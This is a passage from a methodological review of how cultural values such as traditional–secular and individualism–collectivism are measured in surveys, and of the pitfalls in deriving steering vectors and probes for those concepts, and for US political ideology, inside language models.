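On this view, the evidence for an index is its relationship to other facts about societies. Welzel and Inglehart report that their value measures explain 60 to 80 percent of the variation in dozens of indicators of development, cultural legacy and institutional performance across some 100 countries. Welzel (2016), in *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism*, adds the idea of "compositional substitutability". Two populations can reach the same total through different answers, and if equal totals lead to equal outcomes, one set of answers can substitute for the other.

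The critics doubt that the answers can substitute for one another. Rudnev (2016), in *Is measurement invariance just a nonsense?*, asks how valuing independence in children could make up for intolerance of homosexuality. A total of 0.5 might mean valuing independence alone, tolerating homosexuality alone, or a moderate level of both. Sokolov found that the make-up of the total mattered for at least one outcome, an index of effective democracy in 60 countries. Emancipative values as a whole explained 68.5 percent of the variation in the index, and choice and equality alone explained 66.1 percent. Voice added nothing significant once either choice or equality was in the model.

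Welzel and colleagues (2021) offered a second defence in *Non-Invariance? An Overstated Problem With Misconceived Causes*. As the later *Against the Mainstream* (2023) restates it, failed invariance tests are an arithmetic artefact that appears when groups have very different averages on a scale with fixed ends. If half the population says yes to each of two yes-or-no questions, the answers can correlate perfectly. If 95 percent say yes to one and 50 percent to the other, the correlation can't exceed .23, however closely the underlying attitudes are related. A society in which nearly everyone condemns abortion will then mistakenly seem to lack a coherent value, because its members disagree too little for their answers to correlate strongly.

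Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2023), in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, reply that some versions of factor analysis are designed for such scales and treat each response as showing which thresholds a continuous attitude falls between. Sokolov had used such a method, and the index still failed. A ceiling on the scale would shrink a correlation but not reverse it, so it doesn't explain the negative loadings.

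Meuleman and colleagues also object to relying on correlations with outside measures, because doing so assumes that the scores are comparable. For example, if people in rich countries give more liberal-sounding answers to interviewers, an index of liberal values will correlate with wealth even if values are the same everywhere. In *Evidence of Validity Does not Rule out Systematic Bias*, Fischer, Poortinga and colleagues (2023) agree with Welzel that applying invariance tests narrowly can mislead. But they use simulations and the survey's choice questions to show that bias can also affect correlations that match a theory's predictions.

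The critics don't reject all formative measures. In *Measurement Invariance of Liberal and Authoritarian Notions of Democracy* (2021), Sokolov himself defends one that counts authoritarian misunderstandings of democracy, such as the belief that military rule is essential to it. These misunderstandings need not occur together.

The critics have the stronger case on whether a score means the same thing in different countries. The defenders have good evidence that the map captures something about societies. Inglehart and Welzel could predict countries' positions from wealth, the structure of the workforce, years of communist rule and cultural zone. On average, the predicted and observed positions fell within a circle covering less than 2 percent of the map. But this defence applies only to the averages of whole societies, so it doesn't cover using a direction in a language model to score single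 texts or steer single answers.

### Individualism and collectivism

Researchers usually measure "western versus eastern" values by contrasting individualism with collectivism. Geert Hofstede made the contrast famous in *Culture's Consequences* (1980), which used more than 100,000 questionnaires from IBM employees, at first in 40 countries. He based each country's individualism score on its employees' average ratings of a set of work goals. Countries scored as individualist if employees valued personal time, freedom and challenge, and as collectivist if they valued training, good physical working conditions and the full use of their skills. In a later, larger set of countries, the United States scored 91 and Guatemala 6. None of the collectivist goals refers to family or group loyalty, and Hofstede warned against using the scale to describe individuals.

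In *Rethinking Individualism and Collectivism*, Oyserman, Coon and Kemmelmeier (2002) meta-analysed 83 studies that had measured individualism and collectivism directly. They scored the two separately, so a group could be high or low on both. Overall, European Americans valued personal independence more than other groups did and felt less duty to their in-groups. But they were no more individualist than African Americans or Latinos, and no less collectivist than Japanese or Koreans. Among the Asian groups, only Chinese respondents differed strongly from Americans on both measures. A direction computed from American and Chinese texts might therefore reflect a real contrast between the two populations. If the direction were computed from American and Japanese texts instead, the surveys would give much less support for calling its Japanese end "collectivist".

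Vignoles and colleagues (2016), in *Beyond the "East–West" Dichotomy*, tested the related theory that westerners see themselves as independent of others and easterners as interdependent. They developed a questionnaire with 2,924 students in 16 countries, then gave it to 7,279 adults from 55 cultural groups in 33 countries. They needed seven contrasts, rather than one, to describe the answers. These included whether people see themselves as different from or similar to others, decide for themselves or accept influence, rely on themselves or on others, and speak their minds or preserve harmony. Cultural groups combined independence on some contrasts with interdependence on others, and the combinations varied with economic development and religious heritage as well as with individualism.

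Latin America is the clearest exception to the east–west dichotomy. *Outside the "Cultural Binary"* (Krys et al., 2022) reports that Latin American societies emphasise collectivist values at least as strongly as Confucian East Asia does, and most forms of independent selfhood at least as strongly as the West does. A model steered towards "eastern" for Latin American users because both regions are collectivist could wrongly portray those users as seeing themselves as interdependent rather than independent.

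The east–west distinction doesn't match the traditional–secular one. Japan and China are among the most secular countries on the Inglehart–Welzel map, while Inglehart and Welzel find the United States more traditional than its wealth would predict. In their analysis, economic factors alone explained 33 percent of the variation on the traditional–secular axis, and cultural zones alone explained 56 percent. Cultural heritage matters, but they needed several zones to capture it, including Protestant, Orthodox, Islamic and Confucian.

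Researchers have also disputed how well the survey's second axis applies to East Asia. According to Rudnev, Bomhoff and Gu argued in 2012 that the self-expression index is inconsistent there because one of its items correlated with outside variables in the opposite direction from what was expected.

### Whether conservative views go together

People often use "traditional versus progressive" to mean right versus left, which assumes that people with conservative cultural views also hold right-wing economic views. In the United States, people who oppose abortion do tend to oppose redistribution. *Are Cultural and Economic Conservatism Positively Correlated?* (Malka, Lelkes and Soto, 2019) tests whether this pattern holds elsewhere, using surveys from 99 countries. Within each country, it correlates conservative views on cultural issues such as abortion and homosexuality with right-wing views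 on economic issues such as income inequality and state ownership.

A positive correlation between cultural and economic conservatism was uncommon. It was more common for culturally conservative people to hold left-wing economic views. Malka and colleagues interpret this as a contrast between wanting cultural and economic protection and wanting cultural and economic freedom. The positive correlation appeared mainly among politically engaged people in developed countries. Such people probably write much of the political text used to train language models, so a model may represent left and right as one dimension even though most populations don't organise their views that way.

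The survival axis of the Inglehart–Welzel map shows a similar combination across countries. *World Value Survey Data* lists correlations of the survival pole with condemning homosexuality (.78), believing that men make better political leaders (.88) and favouring state ownership of business (.74). On an American scale, the first two answers would count as conservative and the third as left-wing.

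One remedy is to measure economic and social conservatism separately and to say where the definitions come from. Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025) do both in *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, a test of political bias in language models. They write separate economic and social items and limit their claims to American notions of liberal and conservative.

### Contested categories and their poles

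Better surveys would not settle every disagreement about what "traditional" means. W. B. Gallie's *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956) describes concepts whose users can't avoid arguing about their proper use. People use such a concept to praise a complex achievement, and they can reasonably weigh its parts differently. Its meaning also stays open to revision as circumstances change, and each side knows that others dispute its use of the word. Gallie added that the rival uses should descend from a shared exemplar, which keeps them from being different concepts under one name. His examples include democracy, art and the Christian tradition.

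"Progressive" fits most of this description. People who call themselves progressive disagree about whether economic equality, personal freedom or technological change matters most, and the word implies that the changes they favour are improvements. "Traditional" is contested too, since reformers and conservatives in the same religion often both claim to be faithful to its tradition. "Western" fits less well, because people who use it don't share an exemplar. They may mean a region, a religious heritage, a set of political institutions or a level of wealth, so part of the disagreement is ambiguity that a definition could remove.

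Defining a contested concept means taking a side. The World Values Survey describes the movement of populations towards secular and self-expression values as "an emancipatory moral progression". Many people at the traditional end would presumably call it a decline. Sokolov argues that the index of emancipative values is a normative measure because it measures how far a population is from the ideal of a liberal and equal society. In 2016, Rudnev called formative measures authoritarian because researchers declare that a concept exists without testing it against data. Welzel answered that accepting this argument would mean banning all normative theory from science, and that medicine could then no longer define health. This is a fair defence of using norms in science, but a scale that measures distance from one side's ideal doesn't describe what the other side values. A society that scores low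 on emancipative values might be devoted to family, to God or to the state, or it might be poor and insecure.

The two ends of a category may differ in kind. Traditionalism concerns the authority of inherited beliefs and practices, whereas progressivism concerns the direction in which society should change. A trade unionist can defend an old tradition for progressive reasons, and a religious revivalist can demand radical change to restore an older way of life. In the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's circle of values, the opposite of tradition is openness to change, which isn't the same as progressive politics.

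Researchers can test whether two poles are opposites by measuring each on its own scale, as Oyserman and colleagues did. If they are, the two scores should have a strong negative correlation. The test needs one correction, because some people tend to agree with whatever they read, which raises their scores on both scales. Suppose that one attitude raises the first score and lowers the second by the same amount, that the habit of agreeing raises both, and that a is the variance of the habit divided by the variance of the attitude. If the habit and the attitude are unrelated and there is no other error, the correlation is

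r = (a − 1) / (a + 1)

If respondents have no habit of agreeing with statements, the correlation between the two poles (r) is −1. If the habit varies half as much as the attitude (a = 0.5), r is only −.33, although the poles are exact opposites. A weak correlation therefore doesn't show that the poles are separate unless the questionnaire balances statements that favour each pole with statements that reject it.

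A researcher could run the same test inside a language model. They would compute one direction from traditional and neutral texts and another from progressive and neutral texts on the same subjects, then check whether the two directions are opposite. The usual method subtracts progressive texts directly from traditional ones, so it does not test whether they are opposite.

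## What the contrast examples put into the direction

If the traditional texts in a set of contrast examples are longer or warmer than the progressive ones, or if the people in them are more often called Fatima than Emma, the difference in means also includes those differences. *AutoLexSteer* (Wang, Cowley and colleagues, 2026) lists length, syntax, shared vocabulary, answer format and task framing as things that often vary along with the concept.

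In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) contrast a request for a professional email about quarterly performance with a request to text a friend about the quarter to get a "formality" direction. The requests also differ in genre, audience and probably length, so the direction could equally represent email or writing to strangers.

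The content of the examples can also follow a template. One writer might imagine traditional parents as stern and have them forbid things, while another might imagine them as devoted and have them make sacrifices. The two resulting directions could differ a good deal, even though both would be named "traditional".

### A direction that is mostly template

Suppose that activations have only two coordinates. The first is how secular a text's values are. The second is its template, which is positive for a brisk office memo and negative for a warm family story. The writer of the examples puts every secular answer in a memo, at (0.5, 1), and every traditional answer in a story, at (−0.5, −1). The difference in means is

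v = (0.5, 1) − (−0.5, −1) = (1, 2)

The squared length of v is 1² + 2² = 5, and the template contributes 4 of that, or 80 percent. The table gives the scores of four kinds of text on this direction and on the pure value direction, (1, 0).

| Text | Position | Score on (1, 2) | Score on (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular memo | (0.5, 1) | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Traditional story | (−0.5, −1) | −2.5 | −0.5 |
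| Secular story | (0.5, −1) | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| Traditional memo | (−0.5, 1) | 1.5 | −0.5 |

The direction (1, 2) correctly classifies every secular memo and traditional story, including new ones by the same writer, so accuracy on held-out examples would be perfect. But it classifies secular stories as traditional and traditional memos as secular. Steering with it moves the template coordinate twice as far as the value coordinate.

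A researcher can remove this fault with a crossed design, writing half of the secular answers as memos and half as stories, and doing the same for the traditional answers. The secular texts then average (0.5, 0) and the traditional texts average (−0.5, 0), so the difference is (1, 0), which sorts all four kinds of text correctly.

Partial crossing may not be enough. If a fraction p of the secular texts and a fraction q of the traditional texts are memos, then

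v = (1, 2(p − q))

Let p be the share of secular texts that are memos and q the share of traditional texts that are memos. A secular story then scores 0.5 − 2(p − q), which is positive only if p − q is below 0.25. Even if p is 65 percent and q is 35 percent, the score is −0.1, so the direction places secular stories on the traditional side.

### Confounds in real directions

Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) deliberately introduced a topic confound in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*. They took ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark, and sorted the example texts into five topics. One set of examples kept the natural mix of topics, while another set of the same size drew about 90 percent of its examples from a single topic. The direction from the skewed set had a cosine similarity of 0.849 with the direction for that topic, so about 72 percent of its squared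 length lay along the topic direction. Steering with the skewed direction scored 0.306 on a scale from 0 to 2 that combines expression of the concept, relevance and fluency, compared with 0.565 for the direction from the natural mix.

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering*, Ekin and Gandelsman (2026) compute directions for steering image generation from pairs of image descriptions. When the pairs for age contrasted a young woman with an old man, steering unintentionally changed the apparent gender of the person in the picture as well as their age. To fix this, they wrote "person" in both descriptions and averaged only the activations of the words "young" and "old". The pictures then changed mainly in age, but the comparison doesn't show which fix mattered because both were made together. Averaging only the activations of specific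 words would be hard to apply to a cultural dilemma, where usually no single word expresses the value.

The answer label can be a confound too. In *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, Yuan and Vlachos (2026) asked a small Llama model whether one statement follows from another. The model answered "entailment" every time, so it correctly judged that "Alice is a friend of Bob" implies "Bob is a friend of Alice". It was wrong on all 4,957 items where the correct answer was "contradiction", such as the inference from "Alice is married to Bob" to "Alice is married to Alice".

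Yuan and Vlachos subtracted the average activation on failures from the average on successes, a common way to look for a direction that improves reasoning. But the successes were entailment items and the failures were contradiction items, so the subtraction also separated the two labels. They call this the label-outcome confound. Steering raised accuracy on the contradiction items from 0 to 100 percent but lowered it on 500 entailment items from 99.6 to 40.4 percent, because the model answered "contradiction" to 298 of them. Looking only at the contradiction items would have made the steering seem like a complete fix.

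Further tests suggest that the vector mainly made the model more likely to output a particular word. The vector had its full effect when added only at the final answer, and no effect when added only while the model wrote out its reasoning. On three other reasoning tests, adding a constant to the model's score for the label word produced the same accuracy as adding the vector. A direction from principal component analysis, which finds the main line of variation, did similar damage (44.2 percent), as did one built from a standard set of naturally written sentences (35.4 percent).

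The damage may depend on steering strength. Yuan and Vlachos write that no strength fixed the contradictions without harming entailment, but their table lists perfect accuracy on the whole dataset at strengths from 0.25 to 1, below the 1.5 they chose. This discrepancy leaves open how often such a vector would cause harm, but it doesn't undermine their diagnosis of what the vector contains.

A similar test would show whether a "secular" vector built from dilemmas partly encodes the answer "support". A researcher could use the vector to steer the model on questions with no cultural content, such as whether an office should buy new chairs, and see whether the model supports the purchase more often.

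### Directions that change with the format

The format of the examples can affect the direction more than the concept does. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) studied seven relations between words, such as antonyms and plurals, in four models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. They presented each relation as open-ended examples in English, open-ended examples in another language, and multiple-choice questions. For each relation in each format, they computed a function vector by summing the outputs of the few attention heads that do most to make the model continue the pattern correctly. Attention heads are the components that move information between tokens.

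Function vectors for the same relation were nearly perpendicular when one came from open-ended examples and the other from multiple-choice questions. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the vectors clustered by format instead of by relation. The average cosine similarity within a format type was 0.90.

Steering had matching effects. Opiełka and colleagues gave that model a prompt that mixed English antonyms with French translations and ended with "salty". The antonym vector from English examples raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. The vector from French examples mainly raised the probability of the first syllables of French words for "sweet". The vector from multiple-choice questions raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points, because the answers in its examples began with a bracket.

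Opiełka and colleagues also found other attention heads whose outputs depended much less on format. Vectors from these heads raised "sweet" by 35 to 54 points whichever format they came from, but they usually steered less strongly and did almost nothing if the prompt contained no examples of the relation. The model therefore had a fairly format-independent representation of "antonym", but the vectors that steered best came from other heads.

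These vectors come from attention heads, not contrast pairs, and an antonym is a much simpler concept than a traditional value. Still, the result is a good reason to compute separate "secular" directions from dilemmas, essays and short statements, and compare them before averaging.

### Comparisons with neutral text

A template can also mislead the test for opposite poles, which compares separate "traditional" and "progressive" directions, each computed against neutral texts. In *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, Xu and Sun (2026) built vectors for Kantian ethics, which judges an act by the rule it follows, and utilitarianism, which judges it by the welfare it produces. Each vector is the average activation under an instruction to apply the theory minus the average under a neutral instruction. Another language model then scored answers to new dilemmas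 from 0 to 1 for how well they applied each theory.

Each instruction raised the score for its own theory and lowered the score for the other, and the combined difference was between 0.75 and 1 point in all three models. The vectors did not separate the theories, since both moved the two scores in the same way. At the higher of two strengths, between a twentieth and a third of the paired answers were identical word for word.

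Xu and Sun explain this by splitting the vectors into a shared part s and a specific part d:

Kantian vector = s + d

utilitarian vector = s − d

The specific part accounts for only 5 to 8 percent of each vector's squared length, which corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.84 to 0.90 between the two vectors. The shared part closely resembles the vector for an instruction to apply some unnamed ethical framework, so each vector mostly represents the instruction to use a moral theory rather than the particular theory named.

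Directions for "traditional" and "progressive" could share a component, since both kinds of text differ from neutral text by taking a stand on values. If that component is large, the two directions will look nearly identical even when the rest of each is the exact opposite of the other. Subtracting the average of the two directions doesn't help, because the results are always exact opposites, whatever the poles are. A fair test of whether the poles are opposites would estimate the shared component from separate texts, such as ones that take a strong stand on questions with no traditional or progressive side.

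Subtracting one pole directly from the other cancels s, but in Xu and Sun's models, steering along the remaining direction was weak. At its natural strength, it produced about a tenth of the separation that instructions did, no better than a random vector. At higher strengths, it produced a quarter to four tenths of that separation before text quality declined.

The problem depends on the contrast. Vectors built in the same way for optimistic and pessimistic tones shared much less, and each moved answers towards its own tone. The main experiment used only eight test dilemmas, though Xu and Sun repeated its central comparison on 24 more. Scores from a second judge model supported the same conclusions, but its Kantian scores agreed only weakly with those from the first. Xu and Sun recommend comparing every vector with one built in the same way for a competing target. For culture, researchers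 could check whether a "Japanese" vector makes answers more Japanese than a "Korean" vector does.

### Why steering does not single out one direction

Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that steering experiments can't identify a unique direction, however many one runs. For small changes, the model's next-token scores o depend on the steering vector approximately as

o ≈ o₀ + αJv

Here o₀ is the vector of scores without steering, and the matrix J describes how each score responds to each coordinate of the activation. Suppose the later layers do not respond to some nonzero vector v₀, so that Jv₀ = 0. Then J(v + cv₀) = Jv for any number c, so infinitely many directions steer exactly as v does.

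The argument requires steering weak enough for the approximation to hold, and at least one direction that the model ignores on every prompt tested. The second condition isn't guaranteed, because J has more rows (one for each token in the vocabulary) than columns. As evidence that the model ignores most directions, Venkatesh and Kurapath report that activations from 200 prompts varied noticeably in only 57 to 63 of 4,096 dimensions in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. This evidence is weak because 200 prompts, with one activation each, can't reveal more than 199 dimensions of variation, and because a model may respond to changes in directions along which its activations rarely vary. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they haven't shown that the model ignores the low-variation directions.

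They also tested the claim on the behaviour of two models. In each, they built steering vectors for five traits, including formality and politeness, from 50 contrast pairs per trait. They then added random perpendicular vectors and used classifiers to score the resulting texts for the trait. With ten random vectors per trait, the scores changed by an average of 0.12 standard deviations in one model and 0.13 in the other, below their cutoff of 0.2 for a negligible change. In a larger test with 50 random vectors, the average change exceeded 0.2 for sentiment in both models and for politeness in one.

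However, the outputs were not identical. In a separate comparison, the added vectors moved the next-token scores 54 to 105 percent as far as the original steering vector did. The experiments therefore show that many different vectors have similar effects on a trait score, which is a weaker claim than the mathematical one.

The weaker claim still matters for measurement. Two vectors that steer alike can rank texts differently, because the score of an activation a on the second vector is

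(v + v₀)·a = v·a + v₀·a

In the example of memos and stories, if the later layers ignore the template coordinate, the directions (1, 2) and (1, 0) steer identically. But a secular story scores −1.5 on one and 0.5 on the other, so successful steering can't show which is the right scale.

### Examples written by a language model

Researchers often have a language model write the contrast examples. Dang and colleagues generated their dilemmas this way, and people checked them afterwards. The resulting direction depends on what the model that wrote the examples associates with "traditional".

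Those associations seem to be partly geographic. *Mitigating Cultural Bias in LLMs via Multi-Agent Cultural Debate* (2026) reports earlier research in which models used the word "traditional" disproportionately when describing non-Western cultures. *Dual Perspectives in Emotion Attribution* (2026) cites a study that found stereotypes of poverty and traditionalism in model text about other cultures. *InsideOut* (2025) connects such patterns to the idea that every society follows the West from tradition to modernity. If machine-written "traditional" examples have more non-Western settings or poorer characters, the direction will partly measure region or wealth. If a model then appears to represent Egyptian texts as traditional, the reason may be that the "traditional" examples had similar settings.

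Models also exaggerate how strongly people's opinions are correlated. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026), three models answered American surveys in the role of real respondents, given each person's age, gender, race, education, party and ideology. Party accounted for 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in the models' answers as in the respondents' own. Answers on unrelated subjects, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as the respondents' were. A model with this tendency would write contrast examples in which traditional characters are devout, patriotic and deferential all at once, and few would be patriotic atheists. The examples would make "traditional" look like a single attribute even where surveys show that it isn't.

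Machine-written examples may also lack variety. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) compares two models' simulated survey answers with real ones. The most common option received about 46 percent of the simulated answers and 30 percent of the human ones. On one question, 55 percent of people said they were hardly or not at all interested, compared with 5 percent of one model's simulated respondents and 8 percent of the other's. Both studies concern survey answers, so it is uncertain how far the problem extends to contrast pairs, but the texts for each pole could similarly cluster around one type of person.

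Agreement among human annotators is only partial evidence that the examples capture the intended value. Annotators who see only secular memos and traditional stories can agree perfectly by judging style alone. Their agreement is more informative on secular stories and traditional memos, where judging by style would give the wrong label. Even then, it shows only that the annotators understand the category in the same way, which could be because they share a stereotype. A stronger check is to ask people who hold the traditional view whether the examples give reasons they would give themselves.

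Wang and colleagues had annotators check a language model's ratings of steered sentences and report agreement of 0.87 on 200 items. This supports using the model to judge the output, but it doesn't show that the contrast examples differ only in the intended concept.

### Ways to remove the template

The simplest remedy is to keep as much as possible constant within each pair. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) notes that contrasting two alternatives for the same input reduces confounding by content. In *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026), a language model supplied 100 subjects per concept, and the researchers wrote two sentences about each subject, one for each pole. In a pair such as "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad", the chef cancels completely. But for culture, pairs such as "a wedding is traditional"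 and "a wedding is secular" would give a direction for those two words and whatever the steered model associates with them.

Paraphrasing the examples tests whether the direction depends on their exact wording. But paraphrases keep the writer's assumptions, so if the original examples portray a father as stern, the paraphrases will too.

A crossed design can remove any feature that the researcher can name and vary. Covering every combination soon becomes impractical, because six features with two versions each give 64 combinations per pole. Assigning the features at random is usually enough. With 300 texts per pole and memo or story assigned by coin toss, the template coordinate in the earlier example would typically be about 0.08, compared with 1 for the value coordinate.

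Some combinations are hard to write naturally, though. A prayer that argues for secular schooling may read as satire, and the model may process it that way. Other features may belong to the category itself. If respect for authority is part of traditional values, a deferential tone is arguably a sign of those values and shouldn't be balanced across the contrast examples. The researcher has to decide which features belong to the category when defining the construct.

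Using several independent authors helps with features that nobody has thought to name. Suppose each author's direction has three unrelated parts: the value, with a squared length of 1; an assumption that all the authors share, also 1; and the author's own habits, 3. With one author, the template share is 80 percent, as before. Averaging the directions of J authors whose habits are unrelated gives

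template share = (1 + 3/J) / (2 + 3/J)

With ten authors the share is 57 percent, and it stays above 50 percent however many authors are added, because averaging does not remove the shared assumption. Authors from different countries and political camps would share fewer assumptions. Ten runs of the same language model are closer to one author than to ten. A researcher can also build the direction from the texts of all but one author and test it on the texts of the author left out.

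If the researcher has a direction u for a known confound, scaled to length 1, they can project it out:

v′ = v − (u·v)u

Projecting the template (0, 1) out of (1, 2) leaves (1, 0). When Xenos and colleagues projected out the topic they had planted, the steering score recovered from 0.306 to 0.583. They knew the topic in advance, but a researcher with ordinary data may not. Their own method, which doesn't need topic labels, reached 0.543. It suppresses directions along which examples of other concepts vary, so it might not remove a template that occurs only in the target concept's examples. Projection can also remove part of the concept. If the model's directions for formality and traditionalism have a cosine similarity of 0.6, projecting out formality removes 36 percent of the squared length of the traditionalism direction.

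Filtering removes the more obvious faults. For directions between related words, such as "treasury" and "bank", Wang and colleagues had a language model write 500 pairs of clue lists for each word pair. They dropped pairs that revealed the answer, differed too much in length or nearly repeated others, and kept about a quarter. Another filter requires that a probe be able to tell the two sides apart, and a template would help examples pass it.

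### Uses for an impure direction

Venkatesh and Kurapath call the limitation they found "representational, not functional", because the vectors still change behaviour as intended. A novelist who wants dialogue in the style of a pious villager may be happy to get the stereotype and the warm storytelling too, and can judge the result by reading it.

Bias audits can use such associations deliberately. In *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) want their gender direction to include stereotyped traits and occupations as well as pronouns, because a model can discriminate through any of them. They steered models along this direction in simulated court, credit, college admission and medical decisions. The decisions often depended substantially on the direction, even where changing the gendered words in the input had revealed little bias. An auditor still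 has to find out which association was responsible, because a change in a credit decision could come from occupation, which a bank might legitimately consider. Cyberey and colleagues report that steering had little effect on other variables relevant to the tasks.

For other uses, the user needs to know what else the direction changes. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three models towards each of about 50 behaviours and measured the effects on a list of 67 behaviours. Between 33 and 50 percent of the pairs they tested showed a significant side effect. A single pattern, how elaborate or terse the answers were, explained about 64 percent of the variation in the effects, while the length of the answers accounted for at most 19 percent of the effects. Directions with quite different names therefore changed the models' behaviour in much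 the same way.

The cosine similarity between two directions predicted these side effects poorly. Ong and colleagues predicted them better by estimating, from unsteered text alone, how a change at one layer carries through to later ones. For the larger side effects, their method correctly predicted whether steering would strengthen or weaken the other behaviour in 68 to 78 percent of cases. A developer could use such predictions to decide what to test before steering a model towards "traditional", but they cover only behaviours that have a probe.

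## What probes for political ideology find inside models

Political ideology in the United States is the best-tested case of a cultural direction, because every member of Congress has an ideology score based on voting records. Researchers can compare a probe's outputs with these scores, then steer the model along the probe's direction and see whether the political slant of its output changes.

### Scores from roll-call votes

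The standard scores are called DW-NOMINATE, and the political scientists Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal developed them from recorded votes. Their method gives each lawmaker a position, and gives each bill one position for passing and another for failing. Lawmakers tend to vote for the closer outcome:

P(yes) = Φ(u(distance to passing) − u(distance to failing))

Here u falls as distance grows, and Φ converts the difference into a probability. The method selects the positions that make the actual votes most probable. Positions on the first dimension run from −1 to 1, which political scientists interpret as a scale from most liberal to most conservative.

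The method finds the axis that best accounts for who votes with whom, without using the content of the bills. Researchers add the name "liberal–conservative" afterwards. Members usually vote with their party, so the scores mix conviction with party discipline. They can also misplace rebels. For example, a left-wing Democrat who helps Republicans defeat a compromise because it is too timid looks like a moderate on that vote. *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models* (Zhang, 2025) notes the criticism that the scores reduce ideology to partisan divides, but uses them because no alternative has replaced them.

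### Reading ideology from names

Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, trained probes to predict these scores in three open chat models with 7 billion parameters each. For each of 552 politicians from the Congress of 2019 to 2021, they asked the model for a statement by that politician, started the answer with "In 2019, [name] said that", and recorded the activations before the model wrote anything further. They fitted a separate penalised regression to each attention head, of which Llama-2 has 1,024.

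Kim and colleagues trained the probes on half the politicians and tested them on the other half, then swapped the halves. They measured accuracy with the Spearman correlation, which compares two rank orders. The best head in each model reached about 0.85, and averaging the 32 best heads gave 0.86 to 0.89. Nonlinear probes did hardly any better. When the researchers shuffled the scores among the politicians, the best correlation was about 0.15.

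Most of a correlation this high could come from party alone. Suppose that the parties are equal in size and that every Democrat scores below every Republican, which is close to the truth for this Congress. If a probe separates the parties perfectly and has a rank correlation of w within each party, its overall correlation is

ρ = 0.75 + 0.25w

A probe that detects only party, and orders members at random within each party, therefore reaches a correlation of 0.75. A correlation of 0.87 implies that w is 0.48, which means the probe has a moderate ability to tell a centrist Democrat from a left-wing one. Kim and colleagues report a single correlation for both parties together. Separate correlations for each party would show directly how much the probes detect beyond party.

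The models may also have memorised the scores, which probably appear in their training data. To test this, Kim and colleagues applied the same probes, without retraining, to 400 American news outlets, using prompts that ended "[outlet] reported that". The results had correlations of 0.72 to 0.80 with ratings by Ad Fontes Media, whose politically balanced panels score each outlet's articles. News outlets have no voting record or party membership, so memorised scores can't explain this result. The probes seem to detect a reputation for being on the left or the right, which politicians and outlets can share. The Llama-2 probes did less well on 411 political parties outside the United States, with a correlation of 0.53. Nourji (2026) has extended the method to the European Parliament.

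### Reading party from tweets

A politician's name lets the model draw on what it has learned about that person. *The Amplifying Mirror* (Tam, 2026) tested whether a model can detect party from text alone, using 190,491 tweets that sitting members of Congress posted between 2016 and 2023. When asked which party a tweet's author belonged to, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct was right 64.4 percent of the time.

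Tam then trained a probe at each of the model's 32 layers and measured its AUC, the probability that a random Republican tweet scores higher than a random Democratic one. At layer 18 the AUC was 0.945, and 0.935 in cross-validation, which tests a probe on tweets it wasn't trained on. The difference-in-means direction at the same layer had an AUC of only 0.715.

Tam takes the gap between 0.715 and 0.945 as a sign that partisanship occupies several dimensions. But a single dimension could produce the same gap if the probe's weights remove variation in topic or tone, as they removed formality in the earlier made-up example.

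The gap between the probe and the model's own answers is harder to explain. Tam points out that many tweets carry no partisan signal, such as Senator Rand Paul's yearly "Happy Festivus", and that this lowers accuracy more than AUC. Suppose that a share f of tweets carries no signal, and that the model guesses on those and gets all the others right. Its accuracy is then 1 − f/2, so an accuracy of 64.4 percent implies that f is 0.71. But the highest possible AUC on such tweets would be

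1 − f²/2 = 0.75

The probe must therefore use information that the model's answers don't reflect. Tam concludes that the model encodes much more about partisanship than its answers show. The probe may also be detecting individual authors.

Tam used five-fold cross-validation, each time training on four-fifths of the tweets and testing on the rest, but doesn't mention keeping each author's tweets in the same fold. There are about 350 tweets per seat in Congress, so a random split would put nearly every author in both the training and the test data. A probe that learns each politician's slogans, home town and hashtags can predict the party of an author in the training data from a new tweet with no partisan content.

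A linear probe with 4,096 weights can generally sort the average activations of several hundred authors into any two groups, even random ones, although single tweets vary around their author's average. The AUC for politicians the probe has never seen could therefore be well below 0.935. Holding out every tweet by a fifth of the authors would measure that AUC. Kim and colleagues avoided the problem because no politician was in both halves of their data.

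### Information that a model doesn't use

John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced a test for this kind of memorisation in 2019. A probe for parts of speech might learn which words are nouns instead of reading grammar from the activations. Hewitt and Liang therefore gave each distinct word an arbitrary label, which stayed the same wherever the word occurred, and trained another probe to predict these labels. They called this a control task and defined

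selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Nonlinear probes did about as well as linear ones on parts of speech but much better on the arbitrary labels, so their success was weaker evidence of what the model represents.

A control task for the tweets would assign each politician to a random party and give all of that politician's tweets the same label. If a probe could predict these labels nearly as well as the real ones, the original result would mostly reflect the probe recognising authors. The shuffled scores in Kim and colleagues' experiment can't test for this. Memorising one half of the politicians doesn't help a probe predict labels for the other half, so the score of 0.15 reflects chance.

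Even a highly selective probe shows only that the activations contain information about a property. Researchers can test whether the model uses that information by removing it and checking whether the output changes. In a method called amnesic probing, Yanai Elazar and colleagues (2021) repeatedly trained a linear probe and projected out its direction until no linear probe could recover the property. They then measured how much worse the model became at predicting words. They found that a probe's accuracy on a property was a poor predictor of how much the model relied on that property.

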